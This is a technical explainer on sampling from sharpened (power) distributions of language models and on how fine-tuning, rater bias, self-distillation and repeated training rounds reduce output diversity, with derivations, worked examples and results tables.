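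For reasoning tasks, the best proposals came from the base model at a token temperature of 1/α. With this choice and drafts of equal length, the fraction simplifies to the product of the $Z_t$ along the candidate divided by the same product along the draft. In the two-token example, the fraction for a move from ba to ab is 1/0.5 = 2, so the algorithm always accepts that move, and it accepts the reverse move half the time. In effect, the algorithm cools each token's distribution and then corrects the result by more often accepting text that the model predicted confidently.

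The number of moves needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. To reduce this problem, Karan and Du build the response in blocks of 192 tokens. They add a block, make ten moves on the text so far, then add the next block to the result. A move can cut anywhere in the text, so moves made after later blocks are added can still change an early choice.

Each move regenerates, on average, half the text so far. With N moves per block, block size B and final length T, the total is about NT²/4B tokens. For the average response of 679 tokens, Karan and Du calculate 8.84 times as many tokens as in ordinary decoding. Their approximation is loose with so few blocks. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller formula for this multiple, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which comes to about 12 for the same numbers. Both estimates grow with length, so the overhead is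 especially large for long reasoning traces. The moves also have to run one after another. With Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, Azizi and colleagues measured a latency 28.3 times that of ordinary decoding.

### Many candidates in parallel

Azizi and colleagues replace the single draft with sequential Monte Carlo, which grows a group of candidates side by side, one token at a time. Each candidate has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies after every token by

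$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where q is now the distribution that the token came from. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the algorithm duplicates the heavy ones, discards the light ones and makes the weights equal again. At the end, it outputs one candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

Azizi and colleagues prove that a temperature of 1/α uniquely minimizes the variance of this factor among proposals that use only the tokens so far. At that temperature, the factor equals $Z_t$ whichever token is sampled. So token-level cooling is the best starting point for reaching the power distribution, though it is a poor substitute for it.

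The weights still become unequal, because some candidates go through more uncertain predictions than others. If the algorithm applies the full exponent from the first token, it may discard a promising line of reasoning early. Azizi and colleagues therefore raise the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first tokens and adjust the weights so that the final target stays the same.

This method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 28.3 times for Metropolis-Hastings in the same setting. It still computes every token of every candidate, but a graphics processor can handle the candidates in one batch. However, after a few rounds of duplication, all the candidates may descend from the same opening, and the algorithm cannot go back and change it.

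Azizi and colleagues' comparison also includes a method by Ji and colleagues that estimates the sum over futures directly by sampling a few continuations of the possible next tokens. It took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

### Moves at high-entropy tokens

Metropolis-Hastings can revise earlier tokens, but with random cuts it seldom goes back far enough to change an early choice. Suppose that a model chooses between two proof strategies at token 20 of a 1,000-token proof. A uniformly random cut falls early enough to resample that choice 2% of the time, so ten moves have only an 18% chance of resampling it at least once. Most moves only rewrite details of the strategy already chosen.

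Zhou and colleagues cut where the entropy of the next-token prediction has just jumped, because they expect the model to face a choice there. They use the jump rather than high entropy itself because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, and the useful place to cut is at the start. They add a factor to the acceptance ratio for the probability of choosing the same cut in the candidate and in the draft, which keeps the target distribution exact. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, the number of moves needed grows with the number of decisions, whereas with uniform cuts it can grow with the number of tokens.

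Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, go further and skip revision for blocks in which every prediction has low entropy, which make up 56.7% of blocks on the HumanEval coding test. In the remaining blocks, they restart slightly before a high-entropy token and generate five candidates per move. One variant confines each move to the current block, so that compute grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. Their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than their Metropolis-Hastings baseline.

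They leave out the correction for non-uniform cuts, so the result is only approximately a power distribution. When moves stayed within the current block, the responses' average log-likelihoods were statistically indistinguishable from those of standard power sampling. When moves could reach any earlier block, the responses shifted towards higher likelihood. That may help on benchmarks, but it means the distribution is sharper than the nominal α suggests.

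All of these methods target the reference's power distribution without using a reward. Metropolis-Hastings can target the tilted optimum instead if we multiply the fraction in A by exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β). The reward is usually available only at the end of a response, so this helps only once the draft is complete, when an early mistake may be hard to undo.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N is the method that Wang and colleagues use to sample with the likelihood bonus instead of a tempered model. It handles the reward and the sharpening together, by selecting among n complete draws from the ordinary reference with weights

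$$w(y) = \exp\big((\alpha-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Its error of order 1/n follows from a theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which covers the case α = 1 and also gives the constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_n) \le \log\Big(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\Big)$$

Here π_n is the distribution of the selected response, and CV² is the variance of the weights under the reference divided by the square of their mean. The method needs more draws when the weights are more uneven. The same paper proves that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general.

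We can work out the constant for the earlier example with four responses, in which a rare exploit has a probability of 1% under the reference and β is 0.5:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV² | 14.6 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Bound on the KL error with n = 10 | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.048 |
| Draws needed for a bound of 0.05 | 286 | 18 | 10 |

Flattening the reference takes many samples because it gives a very large weight to responses the reference rarely produces. Sharpening takes far fewer here because it favours responses the reference already produces often.

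Sharpening long responses by reweighting also requires many samples. Suppose the log-probabilities of sampled responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats. If we ignore the reward, CV² is exp(100(α−1)²) − 1, which is about 517 at α = 1.25 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at α = 2. Typical responses from the power distribution at α = 2 would have log-probabilities ten standard deviations above the reference's average, so no realistic number of draws from the reference would include one. This is probably why methods for α = 4 build up or revise partial responses instead of reweighting complete ones.

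Reweighting cannot recover a response missing from the draws, because it only chooses among the n candidates drawn. If the reference gives a response probability p, the method outputs it with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$, however high its reward. With 1,000 draws, a correct answer with a probability of one in a million has at most a 0.1% chance of being output. Lowering β doesn't change this limit, which applies to both exploits and good answers.

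### Why sharpening favours short responses

Each token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so adding tokens never raises its log-probability. Mittal and colleagues trace the resulting bias toward short responses to the end-of-sequence token. Generation stops once the model emits this token, so a response that ends early avoids any further drop in log-probability. A distribution that favors high-likelihood responses therefore favors ending early.

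Ordinary sampling doesn't have this bias because there are enough long responses to make up for their low individual probabilities. Sharpening removes this compensation. Suppose a model has just given an answer and stops with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 it adds an explanation, which could take any of 1,000 equally likely forms. At α = 2, stopping has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09, while the explanations together have a weight of 1,000 × 0.0007² = 0.00049, so the power distribution stops 99.5% of the time. Token-level cooling compares 0.09 with 0.7² = 0.49 and stops 15.5% of the time. The length bias is therefore another case of Proposition 1, in which stopping has one future and continuing has many.

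In sequential Monte Carlo, the same bias acts through the weights. A finished candidate keeps its weight, while unfinished ones lose weight at every uncertain prediction.

When the objective includes a reward, the likelihood bonus β(α−1) log π_ref(y) acts as a per-token penalty if α > 1. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, then at β = 0.05 and α = 2 an extra 100 tokens lower the score by 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point a correct answer adds under a reward of 0 or 1. The penalty could help offset a reward model that overrates long answers, but it also discourages the long responses in which a model works through a hard problem. A flattened reference (α < 1) favors longer responses instead.

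Karan and Du nevertheless found that power sampling gave slightly longer answers than the base model, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600. This is probably because ten moves per block do not get close to the true power distribution. Mittal and colleagues argue more generally that sampling methods benefit from having too little compute to optimize likelihood fully, which fits the collapse of their own longer training runs.

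Developers have tried several remedies. Explicit length penalties are heuristics, and Mittal and colleagues note that the right setting is hard to find and varies with context. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the direct advantage of stopping, but the result is no longer a power of the reference, and it rewards predictable padding. For example, a 100-token response with a total log-probability of −20 averages −0.2 per token. If the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.105.

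Averaging over tokens can also distort training. GRPO originally divided each response's loss by its length. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the algorithm in Hugging Face's TRL library, warns that this creates its own length bias, since a long bad answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. One alternative in TRL divides by a constant instead.

Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length by ignoring the token that closes a response, so the model generated up to the limit and every token counted in the likelihood. This made training stable, but they don't recommend it, because a language model should be able to define probabilities for responses of different lengths. The likelihood also includes text after the answer that no user will read, so a response can score well because that text is predictable.

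### What training libraries penalize

Training code samples responses at some temperature T and then recomputes their log-probabilities for the KL penalty. The penalty depends on whether the recomputation also divides the logits by T.

In Hugging Face's TRL library, a function in *grpo_trainer.py* divides the logits by the sampling temperature T, and the trainer calls it for both the policy and the reference. The KL penalty therefore compares two tempered models. Lowering T sharpens both in the same way, so the KL is still zero at the start of training if the policy is initialized from the reference.

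The effect of training at temperature T depends on the temperature at which the final model is used. For a single-token response, the optimum has logits $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + T\,r/\beta$, where $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference's logits. Sampled at temperature T, this model is the optimum for α = 1/T and the chosen β. Sampled at temperature 1, it is the optimum for the original reference with a larger KL coefficient, β/T. Training at T = 0.5 and deploying at temperature 1 therefore doubles the KL coefficient without sharpening the reference. The relation is less simple for longer responses, because the cooling is applied token by token.

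Other code does not divide the logits by the temperature. Examples are the log-probability function in EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX, and the code in Lambert's lecture, which sums the differences between the two models' log-probabilities over the tokens. This is correct when T = 1. At other temperatures, the responses come from the tempered policy while the log-ratios describe the original one, so their average is not a KL divergence and can even be negative. Suppose the reference gives two possible tokens 70% and 30%, and the policy gives them 60% and 40%. The true KL is 0.023. With samples drawn at T = 0.5, the average log-ratio is −0.018, which would act as a small reward for moving away from the reference. TRL's estimate cannot be negative, because it uses ρ − log ρ − 1 for each token, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's.

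None of these defaults sharpens the reference alone. A developer could divide only the reference's logits by T, but this gives the token-cooled reference, which penalizes uncertain text less than π_ref^α does. To target π_ref^α itself, the developer can leave both models unchanged and add the likelihood bonus to the reward, computing its log-probabilities at T = 1. The bonus also introduces the length bias.

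## How reference policies become sharp before and during alignment

Developers rarely choose α, but the reference policies they use are usually much sharper than the pretrained models they started from. Most of this sharpness comes from supervised fine-tuning. Biased rewards, self-distillation and repeated rounds of training can then sharpen the policy further.

### Why fine-tuning concentrates probability

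Supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the demonstrated responses. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the distribution the data came from. If 70% of people finish "I like" with "coffee" and 30% with "tea", that model predicts 70–30. But if the only training example ends in "coffee", the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "coffee".

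Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the gradient to explain this effect. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. A training step changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Every alternative loses probability, even if it would also be a sensible choice. With a step size of 1, the demonstrated token goes from 20% to 43% and becomes the most likely of the four. Further training on this example still raises its probability, because the cross-entropy gradient reaches zero only when the alternatives have no probability left.

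In its simplest form, GEM, Li and colleagues' replacement for cross-entropy, stops raising the demonstrated token's probability once that token is the most likely one. With Llama-3.1-8B and repeated sampling, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points on chat and 8 on code generation, so the choice of loss function explains part of the concentration. Adding a plain entropy bonus during fine-tuning works less well. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised token entropy without improving pass@32. Fine-tuning includes no check on whether the extra variety leads to valid answers.

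Fine-tuning does not just raise the pretrained model's probabilities to a power α. That would keep the tokens in the same order, but in the four-token example, fine-tuning moved the demonstrated token from third place to first. A fine-tuned reference can therefore have low entropy even when no single α relates it to the pretrained model.

Longer fine-tuning generally makes a model sharper. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two coding models on the same 5,000 problems and saved checkpoints during training. Between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, the average entropy of the first generated token fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 0.399 to 0.185 nats for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The decline was not perfectly steady, and first-token entropy can miss variety later in the response. Qwen's single-attempt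 accuracy (pass@1) rose from 15.1% to 18.7% over the same period, so a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would also pick the sharpest one.

### How much sharper tuned models are

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured sharpness with the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\frac{H(y_{1:N})}{N}\Big)$$

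A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Across several tasks, tuned Llama models had branching factors 2 to 5 times lower than their base models did. At the start of a response, the tuned model's branching factor could be ten times lower, at 1.2 compared with 12.

Small differences per token compound over a response. In one public training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor B on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. For a 100-token story, this reduces the effective number of responses, B¹⁰⁰, from about 10⁶¹ to 10³⁷. DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) then lowered the branching factor only to 2.17. Fine-tuning was not always the largest step. In OLMo-2 7B, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13B model,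 fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

Some of this low entropy was already available in the base model. Yang and colleagues generated responses with Llama-3-70B, but took the next word from a small tuned model whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these substitutions came near the beginning of a response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. They suggest that tuning largely teaches a model to open with phrases like "Sure", after which the base model's continuations are predictable. If they are right, a reference policy is sharp partly because it consistently uses one kind of opening.

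The variety of fine-tuning data seems to matter more than its size. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, measuring how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources reduced the total loss of diversity to 38%, so fine-tuning can also make a sharp model flatter. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

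Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on the MBPP coding problems, compared with 83% on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow formatting instructions.

Instruction-tuned models can be extremely sharp when a prompt asks for a random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts the leading option was more than 14 nats ahead, or odds of over a million to one. Sampling at temperature 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

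### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward can also sharpen the reference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters favor familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. They use the reference's log-probability as a measure of familiarity, so the learned reward becomes

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \kappa\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

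where κ is the strength of the bias. The second term is the likelihood bonus that has the same effect as sharpening the reference, with κ in place of β(α−1), so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\kappa/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The raters supply the bonus, and the developer gets a sharpened reference with α = 1 + κ/β without asking for one.

A weaker KL penalty makes this sharpening stronger. Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference favors one of them by 6 to 1. With an unbiased reward, the optimal policy keeps those odds at any β. With the biased reward and κ = 0.1, the odds rise to 36 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 216 to 1 at β = 0.05. As β approaches zero, the probability of the less familiar response also approaches zero. Lowering β to give the policy more freedom therefore makes it less likely to choose equally good responses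 that the reference disfavors.

The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* tested whether a base model's log-probabilities predicted which of two equally correct responses had the higher helpfulness rating, using 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings. The coefficient was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in log-probability raised the odds of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%. The coefficients were slightly smaller, 0.46 and 0.49, when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

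These coefficients must be divided by response length before they can be used as κ in 1 + κ/β, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the response. At β = 0.05, using 0.57 without this division would give α = 12.4. With it, α is only 1.06 if all responses have 200 tokens, and 1.57 if they all have 20, as short jokes might. The measured bias could therefore sharpen short creative answers considerably while hardly affecting long ones.

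The size of the bias is also uncertain because equally correct responses can differ in quality. The more probable response may be clearer or more fluent, and raters would be right to prefer it. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same weakness. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, but this may be because better responses are more probable. One of those datasets also used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

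There is a further complication if the familiarity that raters respond to is that of ordinary text, as a pretrained model would measure it, while the KL penalty uses a fine-tuned reference. The optimum is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\kappa/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

This is an opinion pool with three members. It favors responses that are common in ordinary text, which may not be the ones that are most likely under the fine-tuned reference.

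Typicality bias probably isn't the main source of sharpness in every pipeline. In the public pipeline that Yang and colleagues measured, most of the drop in branching factor came before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that asks the model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which suggests that much of the lost variety is recoverable. A policy can be much sharper for one wording of a request than for another.

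### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model on its own judgments, with the same model acting as student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher sees a correct answer, called the demonstration, and then rates each token of the student's response. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) derive how this training affects the optimal policy in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

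Write y⁺ for a sampled demonstration and λ for the weight of the KL penalty relative to distillation. The objective is

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y^+))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Let i(y; y⁺) be the amount by which seeing the demonstration raises the log-probability of y:

$$i(y;y^+) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

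The two KL terms together contain log π with weight 1 + λ. They also contain log π_ref with weight −(1 + λ), plus −i averaged over demonstrations. Solving for π as before gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y^+}[\,i(y;y^+)\,]}{1+\lambda}\Big)$$

This is the ordinary tilted policy with a KL coefficient of 1 + λ, but the reward is now a response's similarity to the demonstrations, as the teacher measures it, so two correct responses no longer get the same reward. The policy becomes sharper if the more likely response also gains more from the demonstrations, which is plausible when the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers.

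Suppose a model solves a problem by strategy A 80% of the time and by strategy B 20% of the time, and both always work. Demonstrations appear in the same proportions, and each one multiplies the teacher's odds for its strategy by 4. With λ = 0, the optimal odds of A against B rise from 4:1 to about 9:1, which is the effect of α = 1.6. With λ = 1, they rise to about 6:1. If the demonstrations were split evenly between the strategies, the odds would stay at 4:1.

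Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph. Each path ran through a chain of related words, such as birds or fruits, so counting the kinds of words showed how many routes the model used. The training graphs had both short and long routes to the target. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs, but its 64 samples covered fewer kinds of route than samples from models trained with GRPO. When some routes were blocked in a test set, it failed even with several attempts.

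The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice science questions, averaged over four subjects and three runs:

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Contrary to the averages, the self-distilled Olmo model had the higher pass@16 on materials science, 84.1% against 79.6%. Averaging the feedback from three teachers with different demonstrations didn't restore pass@16 for either model.

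The derivation explains only part of these results. It assumes a fixed teacher, but the teacher in the experiments was a moving average of the student, so it could drift with the student. In the example with strategies A and B, balanced demonstrations prevent sharpening. But when Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied varied demonstrations from other models, the students' responses still had little variety. The researchers suggest that the teacher is itself biased toward some responses, and that it scores each token without information about where an unusual response is heading.

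Their results also show that token entropy can be a misleading measure of sharpness, because a reference can look flat token by token and still cover few distinct answers. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar in story writing, where tuning made the models' wording more varied but their meaning less so.

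### Repeated rounds

When each round of alignment uses the previous round's policy as its reference, sharpening can compound along with the reward. Suppose each round raises its reference to the power α before tilting it by the same reward:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

After one round, the log-probability is α log π₀ + r/β, plus a constant. The second round multiplies all of this by α and adds another r/β, which gives α² log π₀ + (1+α)r/β. After n rounds,

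$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\alpha^n}\exp\!\Big(\big(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{n-1}\big)\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The original model's exponent grows geometrically, and so does the weight on the reward, because each round also sharpens the effects of earlier rewards.

Typicality bias compounds more slowly if raters' sense of what is familiar doesn't change. Each round then adds κ/β to the exponent on π₀ instead of multiplying the exponent, so after n rounds the exponent is 1 + nκ/β and the reward has weight n/β. The exponent grows geometrically only if the bias follows the current model, as in self-distillation when the student supplies its own demonstrations. In the example with λ = 0, using the new policy as both the teacher and the source of demonstrations raises the odds of A against B from 9:1 to about 28:1. The table compares the two cases for a first-round α of 1.2.

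| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on π₀, bias follows the current model | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.49 | 6.19 |
| Weight on the reward, in units of 1/β | 1 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 26.0 |
| Exponent on π₀, bias stays fixed | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Weight on the reward, in units of 1/β | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A sharpening that suppresses an exploit in one round may not suppress it over many. In the earlier example with four responses and β = 0.5, sharpening with α = 1.2 lowers the exploit's probability after one round from 9.1% to 4.4%. If every round repeats the sharpening, the probability rises to 17% after two rounds, 54% after three and 99% after five. As the number of rounds grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest r + β(α−1) log π₀. In this example, that response is the exploit unless α is above about 1.49 in every round.

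Real training loops also learn from finite samples, which can remove responses that the formula would only make rare. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations that repeatedly fitted a mixture distribution to selected samples of its own output. When each round's data replaced the previous data, the smallest component vanished with samples of 100 or 300 and nearly vanished with 500. Keeping the old data slowed the loss but didn't stop it. Flattening the final policy could not restore a component with zero probability, although it could undo sharpening that only raised probabilities to a power.

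However, repeated rounds don't always sharpen a language model more than a single one. In the pipeline where DPO and PPO lowered the branching factor to 2.17, Yang and colleagues found that an iterative version of DPO kept more of the fine-tuned model's breadth. They tentatively suggest that this happened because each round refreshed the reference and collected preferences on the model's latest responses, which may have exposed it to good answers that a fixed dataset would have missed. The compounding formula assumes the same reward and bias in every round, but new preference data can change both.

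## Why the reference's preferences survive training and reduce diversity

At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the trained policy keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers. The reference's sharpness therefore still matters after training, because training on the reward doesn't even out its preferences among those answers. Real training runs often end with even more lopsided odds, and researchers give several competing explanations.

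### The odds between two responses

GX-Chen and colleagues base their account of mode collapse on the odds between two responses at the optimum. Rearranging the DPO equation for a tempered reference gives the logarithm of these odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use the version with α = 1.

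When the two rewards are equal, the second term is zero and β has no effect on the odds between the two responses. This is normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets 1. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but the odds between any two correct answers stay the same as under the reference. The forward-KL optimum also preserves these odds, because it too multiplies the reference probabilities of equally rewarded responses by a common factor.

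When the reference gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability after training depends only on β and the gap between their rewards, and it grows exponentially with that gap. A gap of 0.1 makes the better response 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. A learned reward model rarely gives two equally good answers the same score, so at a small β the noise in its scores can determine which one survives.

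If one response has the higher reward and the other is more likely under the reference, a single value of β makes them equally probable:

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\alpha\,\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, including two modes, or groups of high-reward responses. The familiar mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference. The better mode had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy put more probability on the familiar mode at β = 0.15 and on the better one at β = 0.10.

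The table shows how tempering the reference changes this threshold and the odds between two equally rewarded answers when the original reference favors one over the other by 15 to 1.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds between the equally rewarded answers | 3.9 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 225 to 1 |
| Share of the less likely answer | 20.5% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| β at which the two modes in the simulation are equally likely | 0.263 | 0.132 | 0.066 |

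With a sharper reference, a developer has to lower β further before a better response that was less likely under the reference becomes the more likely one. If two answers have the same reward, lowering β doesn't make the less likely one any more likely relative to the other.

These odds apply to whole responses. Sharpening can also make one answer more likely than another when both have the same total probability under the reference. If the first answer has a single wording and the second has its probability spread evenly over 100 wordings, α = 2 makes the first 100 times as likely as the second, for the same reason that it favors stopping early.

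### A model that writes "1" or "2"

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-3B a simple task, which was to generate 1 or 2 at random with equal probability. Either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right XML format, and anything else received 0. At KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one number. In most of them that number was 1, which the base model already preferred.

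The odds formula explains why 1 had the advantage. The optimum keeps the base model's odds, so the formula doesn't explain why 2 disappeared unless the base model almost never wrote it. It also doesn't explain why 1 won in most, but not all, of the collapsed runs. Training seems to have made these policies sharper than the objective's optimum.

### Changing the reward to even the odds

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives good responses a bonus for being unlikely under the reference. It adds two steps to an ordinary update:

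1. Sample a batch of responses and compute their rewards.
2. Among the responses with a reward of at least τ, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Change the reward of every response y that reaches τ to the value below, and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Update the policy as usual.

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

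With this reward, the product π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) is the same for every response above the threshold, so the optimum makes them all equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their usual weights. In effect, MARA sets α to 0 among the good responses and leaves it at 1 among the rest. The change in reward can be very small. If the reference favors "1" over "2" by 15 to 1 and β is 0.01, MARA raises the reward for "2" from 1 to 1.027. With a sharpened reference, this increase must be α times as large.

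On the number task, many MARA runs wrote 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. To test MARA on open-ended requests, GX-Chen and colleagues added it to RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on user chats with a learned reward model. They then used a second reward model to score the trained model's answers to separate prompts, and counted how many of the answers were meaningfully different.

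| | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the improvement with the reverse KL could be chance, but the improvement with the forward KL is more convincing. Every trained model, including both MARA versions, scored below the base model on a diversity measure based on the meaning of the answers.

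The results for drug discovery were also modest. Adding MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for generating molecules, increased the number of unique high-reward molecules by 4% to 13% across two tasks and two reward thresholds. Many of these molecules were probably structurally similar, because broader measures of structural variety hardly changed. On one task, the count of widely separated molecules fell from 67 to 59, though it varied a lot between runs.

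MARA depends heavily on the reward being right. In the earlier four-response example, with β = 0.5 and τ = 1, the rare exploit passes the threshold along with the two good answers, so MARA gives each of the three about 33% of the probability. This raises the exploit's probability from 9% under the ordinary optimum and lowers the average true reward to 0.65, below the untrained reference's 0.70.

A similar problem arises with long responses. If a verifier checks only the final number, a huge number of responses with nonsensical reasoning reach the threshold, and the exact MARA optimum would give each of them as much probability as a clear solution. Training may never reach this optimum, because it adjusts only the responses it samples, but then the method's success depends partly on stopping early.

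### Why full support is a weak guarantee

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a theorem that the optimum has full support (a nonzero probability for every response) whenever the reference does. The paper calls this result "Avoidance of Mode Collapse" and draws the more reassuring conclusion that the policy cannot become deterministic or produce only a few responses.

At common settings, however, the guaranteed probabilities can be far too small to matter. For example, if two responses have equal reference probability, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse one has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if the model had produced a billion samples per second since the Big Bang, the chance of that response appearing at all would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

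Full support also doesn't distinguish collapsed policies from diverse ones. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero for finite inputs, so an ordinary model has full support with or without a KL penalty. The runs that wrote only "1" presumably still gave "2" some positive probability. Sharpening also preserves full support, so the theorem still holds at α = 10, where odds of 15 to 1 become almost 600 billion to 1.

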